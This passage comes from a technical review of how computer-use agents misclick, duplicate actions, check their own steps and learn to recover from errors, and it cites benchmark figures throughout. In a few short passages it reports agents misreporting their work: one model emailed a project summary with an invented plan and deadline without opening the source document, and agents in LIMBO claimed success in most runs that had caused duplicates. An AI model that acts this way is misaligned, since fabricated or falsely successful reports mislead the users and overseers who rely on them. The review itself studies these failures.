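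An undo can also erase good work done after the mistake. In another test, Waghmare and Sufi made a wrong edit to a file, added a legitimate edit, and then tried to remove the wrong one. Restoring a saved copy of the original erased the legitimate edit in all eight cases. A merge that removed only the wrong edit worked in the four cases where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, both edits were on the same line, and the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

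Restoring an old copy of a file discards any correct work done since that copy was saved. This is a serious problem for errors that stay hidden, because an agent may do a lot of correct work in the same file before any evidence of the error appears.

### Five kinds of misclick

The entries in this table are reasoned from how common programs behave, not measured, and the time limits vary between products.

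| Misclick | Available undo | How long it lasts | What the next screenshot shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete instead of Archive in a mail program | An Undo button, then the trash folder | Seconds for the button, often weeks for the folder | The message has left the list, as it would after archiving |
| Confirm, after the page shifts under the pointer | Cancelling the order or booking, if the seller allows it | Minutes to days, but some payments are final at once | A confirmation page |
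| A file dropped in the wrong folder | Ctrl+Z, or moving the file back | Ctrl+Z until the undo history is cleared, moving it back for as long as the file exists | The file has left its old folder, as expected |
| Text typed in the wrong window | Deleting the text | Until something submits or saves it | The text in the wrong place, if that window is visible |
| A second click on Submit | Cancelling the extra order | Until the order ships or the payment settles | Often a single confirmation, although the order history lists two |

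The class of a misclick can depend on the circumstances. A deleted email is R1 while it is in the trash and R4 once the trash is emptied, unless a backup exists. A file dropped in the wrong private folder is R1, but in a shared folder other people may read it before the agent moves it. If the drop replaces a file of the same name, moving the new file back doesn't restore the old one.

The effects of typing in the wrong window vary just as widely. In the networking-site case from Hu and colleagues, the text landed in Firefox's find bar, where it did no harm. The same text typed into a chat window and followed by Enter would go to everyone in the conversation, and in a terminal each line would run as a command.

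Short undo windows are a particular problem for slow agents. In the run where GTA1 got stuck on Chrome's search settings, each step took about 90 seconds. At that pace, an Undo button that disappears after ten seconds would be gone before the agent could click it, and perhaps before it took another screenshot.

### Errors that become permanent at a commit point

A small error is often easy to correct until a later action makes it final. For example, an agent can fix a wrong quantity in a shopping cart with one edit before it clicks Place Order. Actions such as placing an order, sending a message or submitting a form are commit points because they put everything entered so far into effect.

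Hu and colleagues describe a run in which EvoCUA-32B had to order trophies for an office awards ceremony. The source document listed ten award categories, but the agent counted nine and ordered nine trophies. Hu and colleagues call the purchase irreversible. By Waghmare and Sufi's definitions it might be R2, since the agent could perhaps cancel the order or buy a tenth trophy at a known cost. To do either, the agent would first have to discover that it had miscounted.

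The miscount was a reading error, but a misclick could have the same result. For example, an agent could hit the minus button next to the quantity and then place the order without checking the total.

The earlier model of repair assumed that the risk of an error becoming fatal is the same at every step. With commit points, the risk can be near zero for many steps and then jump to certainty. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance per step of noticing and fixing a wrong quantity. The error remains 73% of the time (0.9³) if the agent places the order after three such steps, but only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰) if it places the order after twenty.

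These figures are illustrative, but they show why the order of work matters. Zhai and colleagues recommend postponing irreversible steps so that an agent can adapt when users change their instructions partway through. Postponing them also gives the agent more time to catch its own errors, provided that some evidence of those errors is visible before it takes an irreversible step.

Delay would not have helped another agent in Hu and colleagues' test much. GPT-5.5 had to summarise a project document and email the summary to a colleague for approval. It never opened the document, and sent a summary with an invented work plan, list of collaborators and deadline. Nothing on the screen contradicted these details, so the agent would have had to open the document to find the error.

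### When clicking again does the damage

Suppose an agent clicks Place Order and the page doesn't change. If the click missed, the agent should click again. But the order may have gone through without the page showing a confirmation, and a second click could then buy everything twice.

Two benchmarks measure how often this kind of duplication happens. Their agents send requests to software services instead of clicking, so the rates don't apply directly to misclicks, but these agents face the same uncertainty about whether their first attempt worked.

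*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) introduced LIMBO, a set of simulated services for tasks such as billing customers, sending emails and publishing posts. Li made requests fail in various ways and recorded every effect the services actually carried out. The experiments covered nine models and 25,930 runs. The table shows how often the strongest models duplicated an effect when told to do everything exactly once.

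| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| The service was still processing it when the agent gave up waiting | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

The strong models rarely duplicated a request after a lost reply because they checked the service's records before trying again. Weaker models sent duplicates in 18% of runs. Checking didn't help when the request was still being processed, because the records did not yet show it.

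Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this problem unless the delay has a known limit. Suppose a request times out. It may have been lost, in which case the agent must eventually resend it to complete the task, or it may still be on its way and take effect after the agent has stopped waiting. Until it takes effect, every check gives the same result in both cases. An agent that would resend a lost request will therefore also resend a delayed one, which creates a duplicate.

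The order history shows no new order if a click missed the button, or if the click started an order that is still processing. If the page itself doesn't change, the agent can't tell from its screenshots which of the two happened.

If the agent knows the longest possible delay, it can wait that long and then check. Otherwise, waiting only reduces the risk. In one of Li's tests, delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, with a median of about nine minutes. Under the distribution Li used, about 13% of requests would still be pending after an hour.

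A more reliable solution is an idempotency key, a unique code attached to a request. The service carries out at most one request per code, so repeating the request with the same code is harmless. When Li made every service accept these keys, the agents used them in 98% of runs and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent left the key off its first attempt or changed it when retrying. *RetryBench* (2026), a related benchmark, reports that none of the 432 retries in Li's data that reused the original key caused a duplicate.

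Agents don't always reuse the key. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) cites an earlier study in which agents generated a new key in 29 of 66 recoveries. Wang and colleagues explain that this risk is common because a language model writes each request from scratch, so the second version may differ from the first, and a key calculated from the wording would differ too.

Newer models may also be more careful about retrying. According to *RetryBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol caused duplicates in 65% of Li's tests with slow requests, and GPT-6 Astra did in 25%. LIMBO lets an agent wait, ask a simulated operator for help or report that it is unsure of the outcome, so a cautious model can avoid some duplicates even without a key.

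The second benchmark, *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), tested two small Llama models on 12 office and technical workflows in which a service completed a request but its reply was lost. In the simplest set-up, the software automatically resent any request that appeared to fail, up to three times. This caused duplicates in 53% of trials, including all 400 trials of the five workflows that had no protection against repeated requests. No trial of a database workflow caused a duplicate, because the database rejected the second attempt.

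Adding keys reduced the duplicate rate only to 45%, because just three of the 12 services recognised them. An agent that works through the screen can't attach a key to a click, so it also depends on the website to prevent duplicates, for example by disabling the Submit button after the first click or by placing a single-use code in the form.

Some retries do no harm because the clicks have no effect. In the other trophy run, for example, the agent kept clicking without placing an order. If each click had started a slow order, the same behaviour could have produced dozens of purchases.

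Agents often don't notice that they have duplicated something. In LIMBO, they reported success in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate. Wang and colleagues point out that returning an agent to an earlier saved state doesn't reverse completed payments, and the agent may then make the same payment again.

### Predicting which clicks are destructive

Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025), in *WebOperator*, describe a web agent that tries to identify risky clicks before making them. WebOperator explores several possible sequences of actions and returns to an earlier page when one looks unpromising. Going back works only if the actions in between haven't changed anything lasting, so the software classifies each proposed action with a few simple rules:

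1. If the user isn't logged in, treat the action as safe.
2. If the click is on something other than a button, treat it as safe.
3. If the button's label suggests navigation or a temporary action, such as "back", "search", "refresh" or "export", treat it as safe.
4. If the button opens a pop-up or is disabled, treat it as safe.
5. Treat a click on any other button, or pressing Enter after filling in a field, as potentially destructive.

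After the action, WebOperator checks the type of request the browser sent. A GET request normally only fetches information, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something. If the action did change something, WebOperator discards its record of earlier pages and continues from the current one. This check can't reverse the damage, but it stops the agent from relying on earlier pages it may no longer be able to return to.

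The second check confirmed only about 37% of the first check's warnings. If the agent asked the user for permission after every warning, nearly two-thirds of the requests would be false alarms. The 37% figure does not measure how many destructive clicks the rules missed.

The rules would probably miss some irreversible clicks. A Delete control that the page's code defines as a link would count as safe, and so would a guest's purchase on a shopping site, because the guest isn't logged in. The second check can also fail, because some websites cancel a subscription through a link that sends a GET request, while others use POST for an ordinary search. These examples are inferred from the rules, but Dihan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can fail on complex or unconventional pages. The second check also depends on web traffic, so it can't detect a click that deletes a file in a desktop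 program.

WebOperator selects elements by their identifiers in the page's code, so its rules examine the same element that will receive the click. An agent that works from screenshots supplies only coordinates. If its software checks the label the agent intended to click, such as Archive, it will approve a click that lands on Delete. The software would have to look up which element is at those coordinates just before clicking, and even then the page could shift before the click lands.

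Recognising destructive clicks did not by itself help WebOperator complete more tasks. On 155 web tasks, the success rate stayed at 51.6% when the researchers added this feature and a faster way of returning to earlier pages. It rose to 58.7% when they also added rules for choosing the next action, which include postponing destructive ones. However, the feature may have prevented harm, which a success rate doesn't measure.

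### How often misclicks do permanent harm

None of these studies measures how often misclicks cause irreversible harm. Waghmare and Sufi chose their recovery tests to examine particular claims, not to estimate frequencies. WebOperator's figures count actions that changed a website, whether or not the agent intended them. Li and Sah and colleagues deliberately caused the failures they studied.

Hu and colleagues come closest to answering this question, because they separate misclicks from bad decisions, but they don't sort either group by whether the errors can be undone. The two cases they describe as irreversible, the trophy order and the invented project summary, both began with wrong information. Their published example of a grounding failure, the text in the find bar, was harmless.

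Their counts still allow a rough estimate. A count of root causes can miss a misclick that was corrected, but not one that permanently ruined the task. All grounding failures together started about 6% of the failed runs, so irreversible misclicks probably started no more than that.

The estimate could miss a lot of harm. Each run has only one root cause, so an irreversible misclick that followed an earlier uncorrected error would not appear in the count. An agent can also complete its task after destroying something unrelated, such as the user's unsaved notes. To measure these losses, researchers would need to record the intended target of every click and compare the user's files and accounts before and after each run, including successful runs.

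## How much does checking each action improve reliability?

Checking an action before taking it can prevent mistakes that can't be undone, such as clicking Don't Save and losing the user's notes. Checking afterwards helps only if the error is visible and the agent can still repair it. Some designs include both checks. *WorldGUI* (2025) describes an agent that reviews its plan, decides before each subtask whether to carry it out, and evaluates every action afterwards.

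### What each check can catch

Before a click, a checker can compare the coordinates with the target the agent named, which catches misclicks. It can also judge whether clicking that target makes sense for the task, which catches wrong-element errors. After the click, it can compare the new screenshot with the result the agent expected.

The table applies these checks to the agent that tries to click Save in the spreadsheet dialog and misses. The entries are inferred from how the dialog behaves, not measured.

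| Where the click lands | Judging the plan "click Save" | Looking at the click point before the click | Comparing screenshots after the click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey background | Misses the error | Can catch it | Can catch it, and one more click may repair it |
| Cancel | Misses the error | Can catch it | Can catch it, and repair takes two or three actions |
| Save a Copy | Misses the error | Can catch it | Misses it, because the window closes as expected |
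| Don't Save | Misses the error | Can catch it | Misses it, and repair is usually impossible |

A checker that reads only the agent's written plan approves all four clicks, because clicking Save is correct. To catch the misclick, it has to look at the coordinates. If the agent had wrongly decided to click Cancel, the coordinates would match the plan, and the checker could catch the error only by judging the plan itself.

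After clicking Save a Copy, the agent would have to look beyond the screenshot, for example by reopening the original file. The checker in *EchoPath* (2026), a system that lets agents replay earlier work, accepts some evidence of this kind, such as a record of a completed download. It labels each step as succeeded, progressed, pending or blocked. The "pending" label is useful because a page that is still loading looks much like one where the click missed.

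One drawback of checking before a click is that it takes time. In the travel booking with the moving pop-up, the close button would drift further from its old position while the checker examined the screenshot.

### How detection and false alarms change the error rate

A checker can leave an error in place by missing it, or by detecting it when the agent then fails to repair it. It can also create an error by rejecting a correct step and prompting a needless correction. Let e be the agent's error rate per step, s the share of errors the checker detects, and ρ the share of detected errors the agent repairs. Let f be the share of correct steps that the checker wrongly rejects, and h the chance that a needless correction does harm. The remaining error rate is the sum of three parts:

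- errors the checker misses: e(1 − s)
- errors it detects but the agent doesn't repair: es(1 − ρ)
- correct steps spoiled by a needless correction: (1 − e)fh

The first two add up to e(1 − sρ), so

remaining error = e(1 − sρ) + (1 − e)fh

Unlike the chain of clean, contaminated and failed runs, this formula treats detection and repair as part of the step where the error happens.

As an illustration, take an agent that goes wrong on 3% of its steps, with a checker that detects 80% of errors and rejects 5% of correct steps. The agent repairs 90% of the detected errors, and one needless correction in ten does harm. Then

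0.03 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) + 0.97 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0084 + 0.0049 ≈ 0.013

Checking cuts the error rate from 3% to 1.325%. If every remaining error is fatal, the agent's chance of completing 100 steps rises from about 5% (0.97^100) to about 26% (0.98675^100).

Even so, two-thirds of the checker's alarms are false. In 100 steps, it raises about 2.4 alarms for real errors and 4.9 for correct steps, because correct steps are far more common. These false alarms account for more than a third of the remaining error.

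Checking helps only if the errors it removes outnumber the errors it adds:

esρ > (1 − e)fh

With the values above, the checker reduces errors only if the agent's error rate is above about 0.7% per step. It would nearly double an error rate of 0.3%, to about 0.6%. The scores in the earlier table imply a rate of about 0.3% for Claude Fable 5.1, if it makes 318 calls per task. A checker that helps today's weaker agents may therefore make stronger ones less reliable.

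### Checks before the click

In *Look Before You Leap*, Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic model, GUI-Critic-R1, to check each action before the agent carries it out. The critic describes the screenshot, predicts what the action will do, and judges whether the action is correct. If the action is wrong, the critic suggests a better one, and the agent reconsiders.

Wanyan and colleagues tested the critic on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks. The agent completed 22.4% of the tasks alone and 27.6% with the critic, a gain of about six tasks. When OpenAI's GPT-4o checked actions instead, the success rate stayed at 22.4% if it checked them beforehand and rose to 25.0% if it checked them afterwards. The researchers explain that checking beforehand requires predicting an action's result, which GPT-4o did poorly.

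In the paper's separate test of the critics, GUI-Critic-R1's main advantage over GPT-4o was in its suggestions, which matched the right action 39% to 52% of the time, compared with 28% to 41% for GPT-4o. This points to another explanation, because better suggestions raise ρ in the formula, the share of detected errors that the agent repairs. GUI-Critic-R1 judged actions more accurately than GPT-4o for new instructions in familiar phone apps (69.2% versus 66.0%), but less accurately in unfamiliar apps (58.8% versus 62.3%) and on websites (63.1% versus 68.5%).

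In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) had people label 738 actions that a model had proposed on phones, websites and desktops. GPT-5 and OS-Oracle-7B, the critic the team trained, did best, each judging about 68% of the actions correctly. When OS-Oracle-7B checked the actions of UI-TARS-1.5-7B on OSWorld, with up to three attempts per action, the agent's success rate rose from 29.2% to 31.0%, or about seven more tasks out of 369. Using GPT-4o as the critic tended to lower the agent's success rate.

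OS-Oracle-7B's accuracy of 68% counts missed errors and false alarms together, but the critic's F1 score allows a rough estimate of each. F1 combines precision, the share of approved actions that were correct, with recall, the share of correct actions that the critic approved. The published scores imply that about half of the 738 actions were correct, and that OS-Oracle-7B detected about half of the wrong actions and rejected between 10% and 24% of the correct ones. These estimates assume that F1 was calculated for correct actions, which fits the pattern of scores.

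With rates like those, the critic would help little if an agent erred on only 3% of its steps. UI-TARS-1.5-7B fails most OSWorld tasks and probably errs more often, giving the critic more mistakes to catch.

*A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares a weaker and a stronger agent using the same two critics, GUI-Critic-R1 and the researchers' own system, HiViG. HiViG draws a red X on the screenshot where the agent proposes to click. Its critic identifies the element under the X, predicts what the click will do, and explains any error so that the agent can revise the action. HiViG also gives the agent a running summary of what it has achieved. During training, the researchers hid the agent's stated intention in 30% of the examples to stop the critic relying on the text.

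The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Tasks | Qwen3-VL-32B alone | With GUI-Critic-R1 | With HiViG | Gemini-3-Flash alone | With GUI-Critic-R1 | With HiViG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 13.0 | 13.6 | 25.3 | 30.5 | 22.1 | 45.5 |
| Phone | 44.2 | 49.3 | 51.5 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 61.6 |
| Windows desktop | 35.7 | 34.4 | 38.0 | 35.8 | 32.5 | 44.2 |
| Average | 31.0 | 32.4 | 38.3 | 41.4 | 36.1 | 50.4 |

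GUI-Critic-R1, which was trained on phone data, raised the weaker agent's score on the phone tasks by 5.1 percentage points and lowered the stronger agent's by 4.4. The break-even formula predicts this result when a critic is less reliable than the agent it judges, although the agents may also differ in how readily they follow bad advice.

HiViG's average gain of 9.0 points for Gemini-3-Flash is far larger than the other critics' gains. Lee and colleagues report that both the click-point check and the running summary contributed to it. The summary can prevent planning errors unrelated to where a click lands, so 9.0 points is an upper estimate of what checking the click point achieved for this agent.

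### Checks after the click

Judging an action from screenshots taken before and after it is easier than judging it in advance, because the critic doesn't have to predict the result. In *VisCritic*, Qian (2026) trained such a critic to recognise whether an action succeeded and to distinguish a click that did nothing from one that hit the wrong target. On AndroidWorld, its precision was 87.1% and its recall was 83.4%.

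These figures measure how well the critic recognises successful actions, not how well it detects errors. A recall of 83.4% means that it rejected 16.6% of the successful actions. The share of failures it detected depends on how many actions in the test succeeded. If half did, it detected about 88%.

Bu and colleagues used a similar before-and-after critic to select training data. It agreed with human reviewers on 90.6% of steps, compared with 88.7% for their critic that judged actions beforehand. Agreement alone can be misleading, because a critic that approved everything would agree with the reviewers 90% of the time if only 10% of the steps were wrong.

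The next table shows the formula's results for these critics, given a repair rate of 90% and a 10% chance that a needless correction does harm. The rates for OS-Oracle-7B are midpoints of the estimated ranges. The results for Bu and colleagues' critic are based on the assumption that it was equally accurate on right and wrong steps.

| Checker | Errors detected | Correct steps rejected | Error rate after checking, if 3% before | Break-even error rate |
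|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 80% | 5% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| OS-Oracle-7B, before the action | about 52% | about 17% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| VisCritic, after the action | about 88% | 16.6% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Bu and colleagues' critic, after the action | 90.6% | 9.4% | 1.5% | 1.1% |

The critics evaluated different actions, so the table can't be used to rank them. It suggests that the 5% false-alarm rate in the illustration is too low. A check made after an irreversible click also can't achieve a 90% repair rate.

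Even for harmless clicks, 90% may be too high. In *Don't Act Blindly*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called VeriGUI to write down what it expects each action to do and check that expectation at the next step. To simulate a missed click, they showed agents an unchanged screen and a history that listed the last action as carried out. The larger version of VeriGUI chose a correct recovery action in 52.5% of cases, compared with 21.9% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 repeated the failed action in only 11.0% of cases, but the different actions it tried were usually wrong too.

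These percentages combine detection and repair, which corresponds to sρ in the formula. Replacing the illustration's 0.72 with 0.525 leaves an error rate of 1.9% and lowers the chance of completing 100 steps from 26% to 15%. The test covers only clicks that leave the screen unchanged, which should be the easiest to notice.

### What happens when researchers switch checking off

A high detection rate doesn't guarantee that an agent completes more tasks, so researchers measure the check's effect on task completion by running the same system with and without it.

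Qian tested the check after each action on 34 AndroidWorld tasks with an agent called ShowUI. The full system completed 24.8% of them, compared with 21.4% without the check, a difference of about one task averaged over three runs. A simpler critic that compared raw pixels reached 21.2%, probably because animations and small shifts on the page register as meaningful changes. VisCritic has trouble when a small change matters, such as a counter going from 3 to 4.

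*Adaptive Multimodal Agents-Based Framework for Automatic Workflow Execution* (2026) reports almost no benefit from checking each action. Over 100 episodes, adding a verifier without an informative history raised the overall score by 0.07 percentage points, and scores fell slightly in two kinds of task. In a review of 50 failed episodes, the researchers attributed 14% to the verifier rejecting correct actions.

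Gains may be small partly because most checkers judge only the latest action. Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026) observed in *BEAP-Agent* that when an agent recognises an error, the cause is usually more than one step back. Their agent can therefore return through several earlier states. GPT-4o plans the work and decides after every action whether to continue or go back, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B carries out the actions on screen.

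On OSWorld, BEAP-Agent completed 28.2% of tasks, compared with 26.3% when the researchers removed its ability to go back, a difference of about seven tasks. The full agent tried to go back in 35.8% of tasks, or about 132, and reached a valid earlier state in 65.5% of attempts. In most of those tasks, it presumably failed again after returning or would have recovered anyway. Lu and colleagues don't report the variation between runs, so the seven-task gain is uncertain.

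Removing the component that tracks progress lowered the success rate further, to 23.6%. That component also updates the plan, so the drop can't be attributed to error checking alone.

### Why a second attempt often repeats the first mistake

A missed click is a sign that the target is hard, so a second attempt is also more likely to miss. If every click had the same chance of missing, a second attempt would nearly always work.

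An agent might miss each of nine ordinary buttons 1% of the time and one tiny icon 50% of the time. If it clicks all ten equally often, 5.9% of its clicks miss. After a miss, there is an 85% chance that the target was the tiny icon, so the next attempt at the same target misses about 43% of the time. The repair rate is therefore about 57%, compared with 94% if every target had the average miss rate.

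Even that is optimistic if the model, given the same screenshot and instruction, produces almost the same click point again, as GTA1 did in its attempts to change Chrome's search engine.

An agent and its checker can also make the same mistakes. A model that mistakes the Save a Copy icon for the Save icon will probably do so again when asked to check the click. It then catches a smaller share of its own errors than its average accuracy suggests.

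Choosing between several proposed actions has the same weakness. Lee and colleagues also tested two methods in which the agent proposes two actions and another model scores them to choose one. Gemini-3-Flash completed 41.0% and 40.9% of tasks with these methods, compared with 41.4% without them. Lee and colleagues point out that scoring can't help if all the proposals are wrong. The scoring models may also have chosen badly.

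### Changing the second attempt

To make a retry different, the agent can enlarge the area around the target, use a different grounding model, or avoid the click altogether.

Kwak and colleagues measured how zooming in affects accuracy. Without zooming, the grounding model UI-TARS-72B found 37.1% of the small targets on ScreenSpot-Pro. When the system first narrowed the screen to a region about 1,000 pixels across, accuracy rose by 28.5 percentage points. On OSWorld-G, which uses ordinary desktop screens, the gain was 2.2 points. On ScreenSpot-v2, where the model already found 90.3% of targets, accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Zooming in is therefore a good response to a missed toolbar icon but unnecessary for a large button, and it can remove context the model needs.

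Zooming in can also cut the target out of the picture. Kwak and colleagues' system, MEGA-GUI, widens the view again when the model's predicted point falls outside the current region. This raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro by an average of 2.2 points across twelve set-ups, compared with a version that could only zoom in.

Part of the 28.5-point gain comes from using a second model, because Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the region and UI-TARS-72B then chose the point. Gemini 2.5 Pro found only 7.0% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro by itself, but the two models together found about 66%, so a model that is poor at precise clicking can still be good at finding the right part of the screen. Kwak and colleagues found more generally that models differ in the image sizes they handle best. All of these figures are for first attempts, so they don't show how often a second model succeeds after the first has missed.

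Using the keyboard avoids aiming entirely, which makes it the largest change from the first attempt. An agent that keeps missing Save in the dialog could press Escape to return to the spreadsheet, if the program supports it, and then press Ctrl+S. But the keystroke goes to whichever window is active, and the agent has to know the right shortcut. In GUI-RobustEval, agents also recovered less often from a wrong shortcut, command or function than from a grounding failure.

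### What checking costs

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar et al.) found that calls to large models for planning and reflection took up most of an agent's running time. A checker that uses another large model adds more calls at every step. HiViG's critic updates the summary and then judges the proposed action, and the agent may have to propose a second one. *GAIA* (2026), which describes a system for training critics, notes that critics trained to reason at length are slower because they write more text.

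Smaller checks can be much faster. VisCritic adds 66 milliseconds per step when it runs after the action, while the screen typically takes one to three seconds to respond. However, it needs a model with about six billion additional parameters, which can run on a separate graphics processor.

Checking can also prevent wasted actions, which offsets some of the time it adds. The smaller version of VeriGUI took 1.85 seconds per step, 75% longer than the model it was built from, but only 26% longer per task (15.3 seconds instead of 12.1). Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller increase per task to the agent escaping from loops of failed actions. Wanyan and colleagues compared the number of steps on tasks where the checked and unchecked agents had the same result. The agent needed fewer steps in 31.8% of those tasks when GUI-Critic-R1 checked actions beforehand, compared with 18.3% when GPT-4o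 checked them afterwards. A check beforehand can stop a wrong action that the agent would otherwise have to undo.

False alarms can use up a large part of a step budget. In the 100-step illustration, the checker raises about seven alarms, five of them false. If the agent backtracked after every alarm and took 2.7 steps each time, which is BEAP-Agent's average, it would use about 20 extra steps. About 13 of those steps would undo correct work, which the agent would then have to redo.

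Even without a separate critic, an agent can check too much. Bu and colleagues report that the agent they trained to notice its own errors sometimes reflected too much and wasted its budget.

*Adaptive Multimodal Agents-Based Framework for Automatic Workflow Execution* proposes adjusting how readily the verifier intervenes based on its confidence. A stricter threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but misses more errors, so the best setting depends on how often the agent errs. If a stricter threshold reduced detection from 80% to 60% and false alarms from 5% to 1%, an agent that errs on 3% of its steps would end up with an error rate of 1.5%, slightly worse than the 1.3% with the original verifier. For an agent that errs on 0.3% of its steps, the stricter verifier would lower the error rate to about 0.24%, whereas the original would raise it to about 0.6%.

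## Can agents be trained to recover from their own errors?

A separate checker takes extra time at every step. Developers can instead train the agent to notice and repair its own mistakes. They usually train computer-use agents by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the next action in a recorded run. An agent trained this way can learn to repair errors only if the recordings contain errors and repairs, and most recordings contain neither.

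### What flawless recordings leave out

A model's training data may include a thousand examples of somebody clicking Save, but if it comes only from flawless recordings, the next screenshot always shows that the file has been saved. No example shows the dialog still open after a missed click, so the model has no example of what to do next.

Training can also weaken a model's ability to notice a failed action. In *GUI-Reflection*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed models two consecutive phone screenshots and asked whether the action between them had achieved a stated purpose. The general-purpose model InternVL2.5-8B recognised 51.1% of failed actions, but only 21.6% after ordinary training on screens, such as locating buttons and reading text. Its recognition of successful actions rose from 74.5% to 94.4%, so its overall accuracy fell only from 62.8% to 58.0%. The training had mostly made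 the model more likely to judge that an action had worked. This happened before the model was trained to imitate recorded runs, so error-free recordings can't have caused the change, but they wouldn't correct it either.

After Wu and colleagues added exercises in spotting and undoing mistakes to the model's training, it detected 93.5% of failed actions but misclassified 18.4% of successful ones as failures. Under the repair and harm rates assumed in the earlier comparison of checkers, such checking would help only an agent that makes mistakes on more than about 2% of its steps.

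In another exercise, researchers told a model where it had clicked wrongly and let it try again up to twice. On ScreenSpot-v2, the model with ordinary training corrected about 7% of its misses, and the model with the extra exercises corrected about 28%. The ordinary model would have found more targets with three independent attempts than it did with this feedback. Training can therefore make retries more useful, but an agent at work must first discover that it missed.

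### Human slips and injected errors

One way to teach recovery is to keep the mistakes people make while recording demonstrations. *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) deliberately keeps them in AgentNet, its collection of about 22,600 recorded computer tasks. A language model compares the screenshots before and after each action and marks wrong or redundant steps. The agent doesn't train on the marked steps, so it doesn't learn to imitate them, but it does train on the steps that follow, whose written reasoning can refer back to the mistake. If somebody clicked Cancel instead of Save, for example, the agent would learn to reopen the dialog but not to click Cancel.

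A 7-billion-parameter model completed 15.3% of OSWorld tasks, up from 11.5%, when its training data included this more detailed reasoning. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the model had become better at correcting itself. But the new reasoning also contained more planning and more reminders of earlier steps, either of which could have helped.

GUI-Reflection adds errors to flawless recordings of phone tasks in two ways. The first changes the instruction so that a recorded action becomes a mistake. For example, if the recording opens one calendar app, a language model can rewrite the task to require a different one, then write a next step in which the agent notices the mistake and goes back. The second inserts an action that does nothing, such as a click on a plain label, before the correct action. Neither requires running the app, because the recording already supplies the screenshots.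 When the agent presses Back to recover, the method assumes that the previous screen returns.

The agent then practises on simulated phones. When it fails, a language model finds its first wrong action and writes two new training examples, one showing what the agent should have done and one showing how it should have responded after the mistake. On a set of harder tasks, the agent's success rate was 14.6% when it trained without examples of errors, 23.6% when its initial training included the artificial errors, and 34.7% when it also learned from its failures in practice. Some of the new examples teach the agent to avoid the error, so the last gain reflects prevention as well as recovery.

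### Do the training errors match real ones?

Hu and colleagues estimate that execution errors, such as misclicks, made up 71.2% of the root causes in a sample of 100 GUI-Reflection runs. Their estimate for AgentNet, given earlier, was 84.3%, compared with 19.1% in agents' own long failures. Errors in both collections become visible within a step, compared with a median of 17 steps in the long failures. An agent trained on these collections gets practice at noticing that it missed a button, but little at tracing a wrong total back to an outdated file.

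The mismatch is probably smaller than it looks, because the 19.1% excludes errors that the agents corrected and comes from much longer tasks. In GUI-RobustEval, which uses the shorter OSWorld tasks, grounding failures were the most common error, with about a fifth of the labels. The older collections may therefore suit misclicks fairly well, even though they contain little about bad plans and misread screens.

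Bu and colleagues tested whether the source of the errors matters. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of 100,000 steps. They took the human steps from AgentNet and the agent steps from their own method. A step is reflective when the agent's reasoning responds to an earlier problem.

| Ordinary steps | Reflective steps | Tasks completed after an error | OSWorld tasks completed |
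|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 human | None | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| 90,000 human | 10,000 human | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| 90,000 human | 10,000 agent | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| 90,000 agent | 10,000 agent | 22.1% | 21.4% |

Training on reflections about agents' errors raised the recovery rate by 9.1 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for reflections about human slips. The test probably favours the agent data somewhat, because some of the test's errors come from OpenCUA-7B and a version of UI-TARS, and models from both families also produced training runs. The training tasks did not overlap with the test.

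### How RoTS produces errors and repairs

Bu and colleagues call their method Robustness-driven Trajectory Synthesis, or RoTS. It arranges an agent's runs as a tree, in which runs share a beginning and then branch:

1. The agent attempts a task four times from the start, and a language model judges which runs succeeded.
2. In the successful runs, the software looks for fragile steps, where the agent could easily have gone wrong. It asks the agent for several possible next actions at each step, and a critic model judges them.
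3. The software replays a run up to a fragile step and lets the agent continue from there, which can expose a new way of failing.
4. In the failed runs, a language model looks for the step where things went wrong. It compares each run with others that share its beginning, and writes advice on how to repair the error.
5. The software replays the failed run up to that step, and an agent tries to complete the task with the advice.
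6. Critics remove wrong steps from all the runs. The correct steps become training examples, and any earlier mistakes remain visible in their history.

The software chooses where to branch by giving each step a fragility score:

fragility = (1 − r) + c√(ln(V_p + 1)/(V + 1))

Here r is the share of the agent's proposed actions that the critic judges correct. If the critic judges one of four proposed clicks in the Save dialog correct, 1 − r is 0.75, and it falls to zero if all four are correct. V is the number of times the software has branched from this step, V_p is the same count for the previous step, and c is a constant set to 0.25. The second term favours steps that the software has rarely branched from.

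After the first four runs, the software carries out 32 rounds, each with one exploratory run and one repair run, for a total of 68 runs per task. Bu and colleagues did this with three agents on 20,000 tasks, which took 16 days and cost about $48,000.

One experiment compared models trained on data from different versions of the method to see what each part contributes. Every version supplied 90,000 ordinary steps and 10,000 reflective ones.

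| How the runs were produced | Errors noticed | Tasks completed after an error | OSWorld tasks completed | OSWorld tasks completed in all four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs only | 19.9% | 12.1% | 18.1% | 8.6% |
| With branching from fragile steps | 22.5% | 14.4% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| With repair of failed runs | 28.3% | 18.1% | 19.5% | 12.1% |
| With both | 32.1% | 22.1% | 21.4% | 14.1% |

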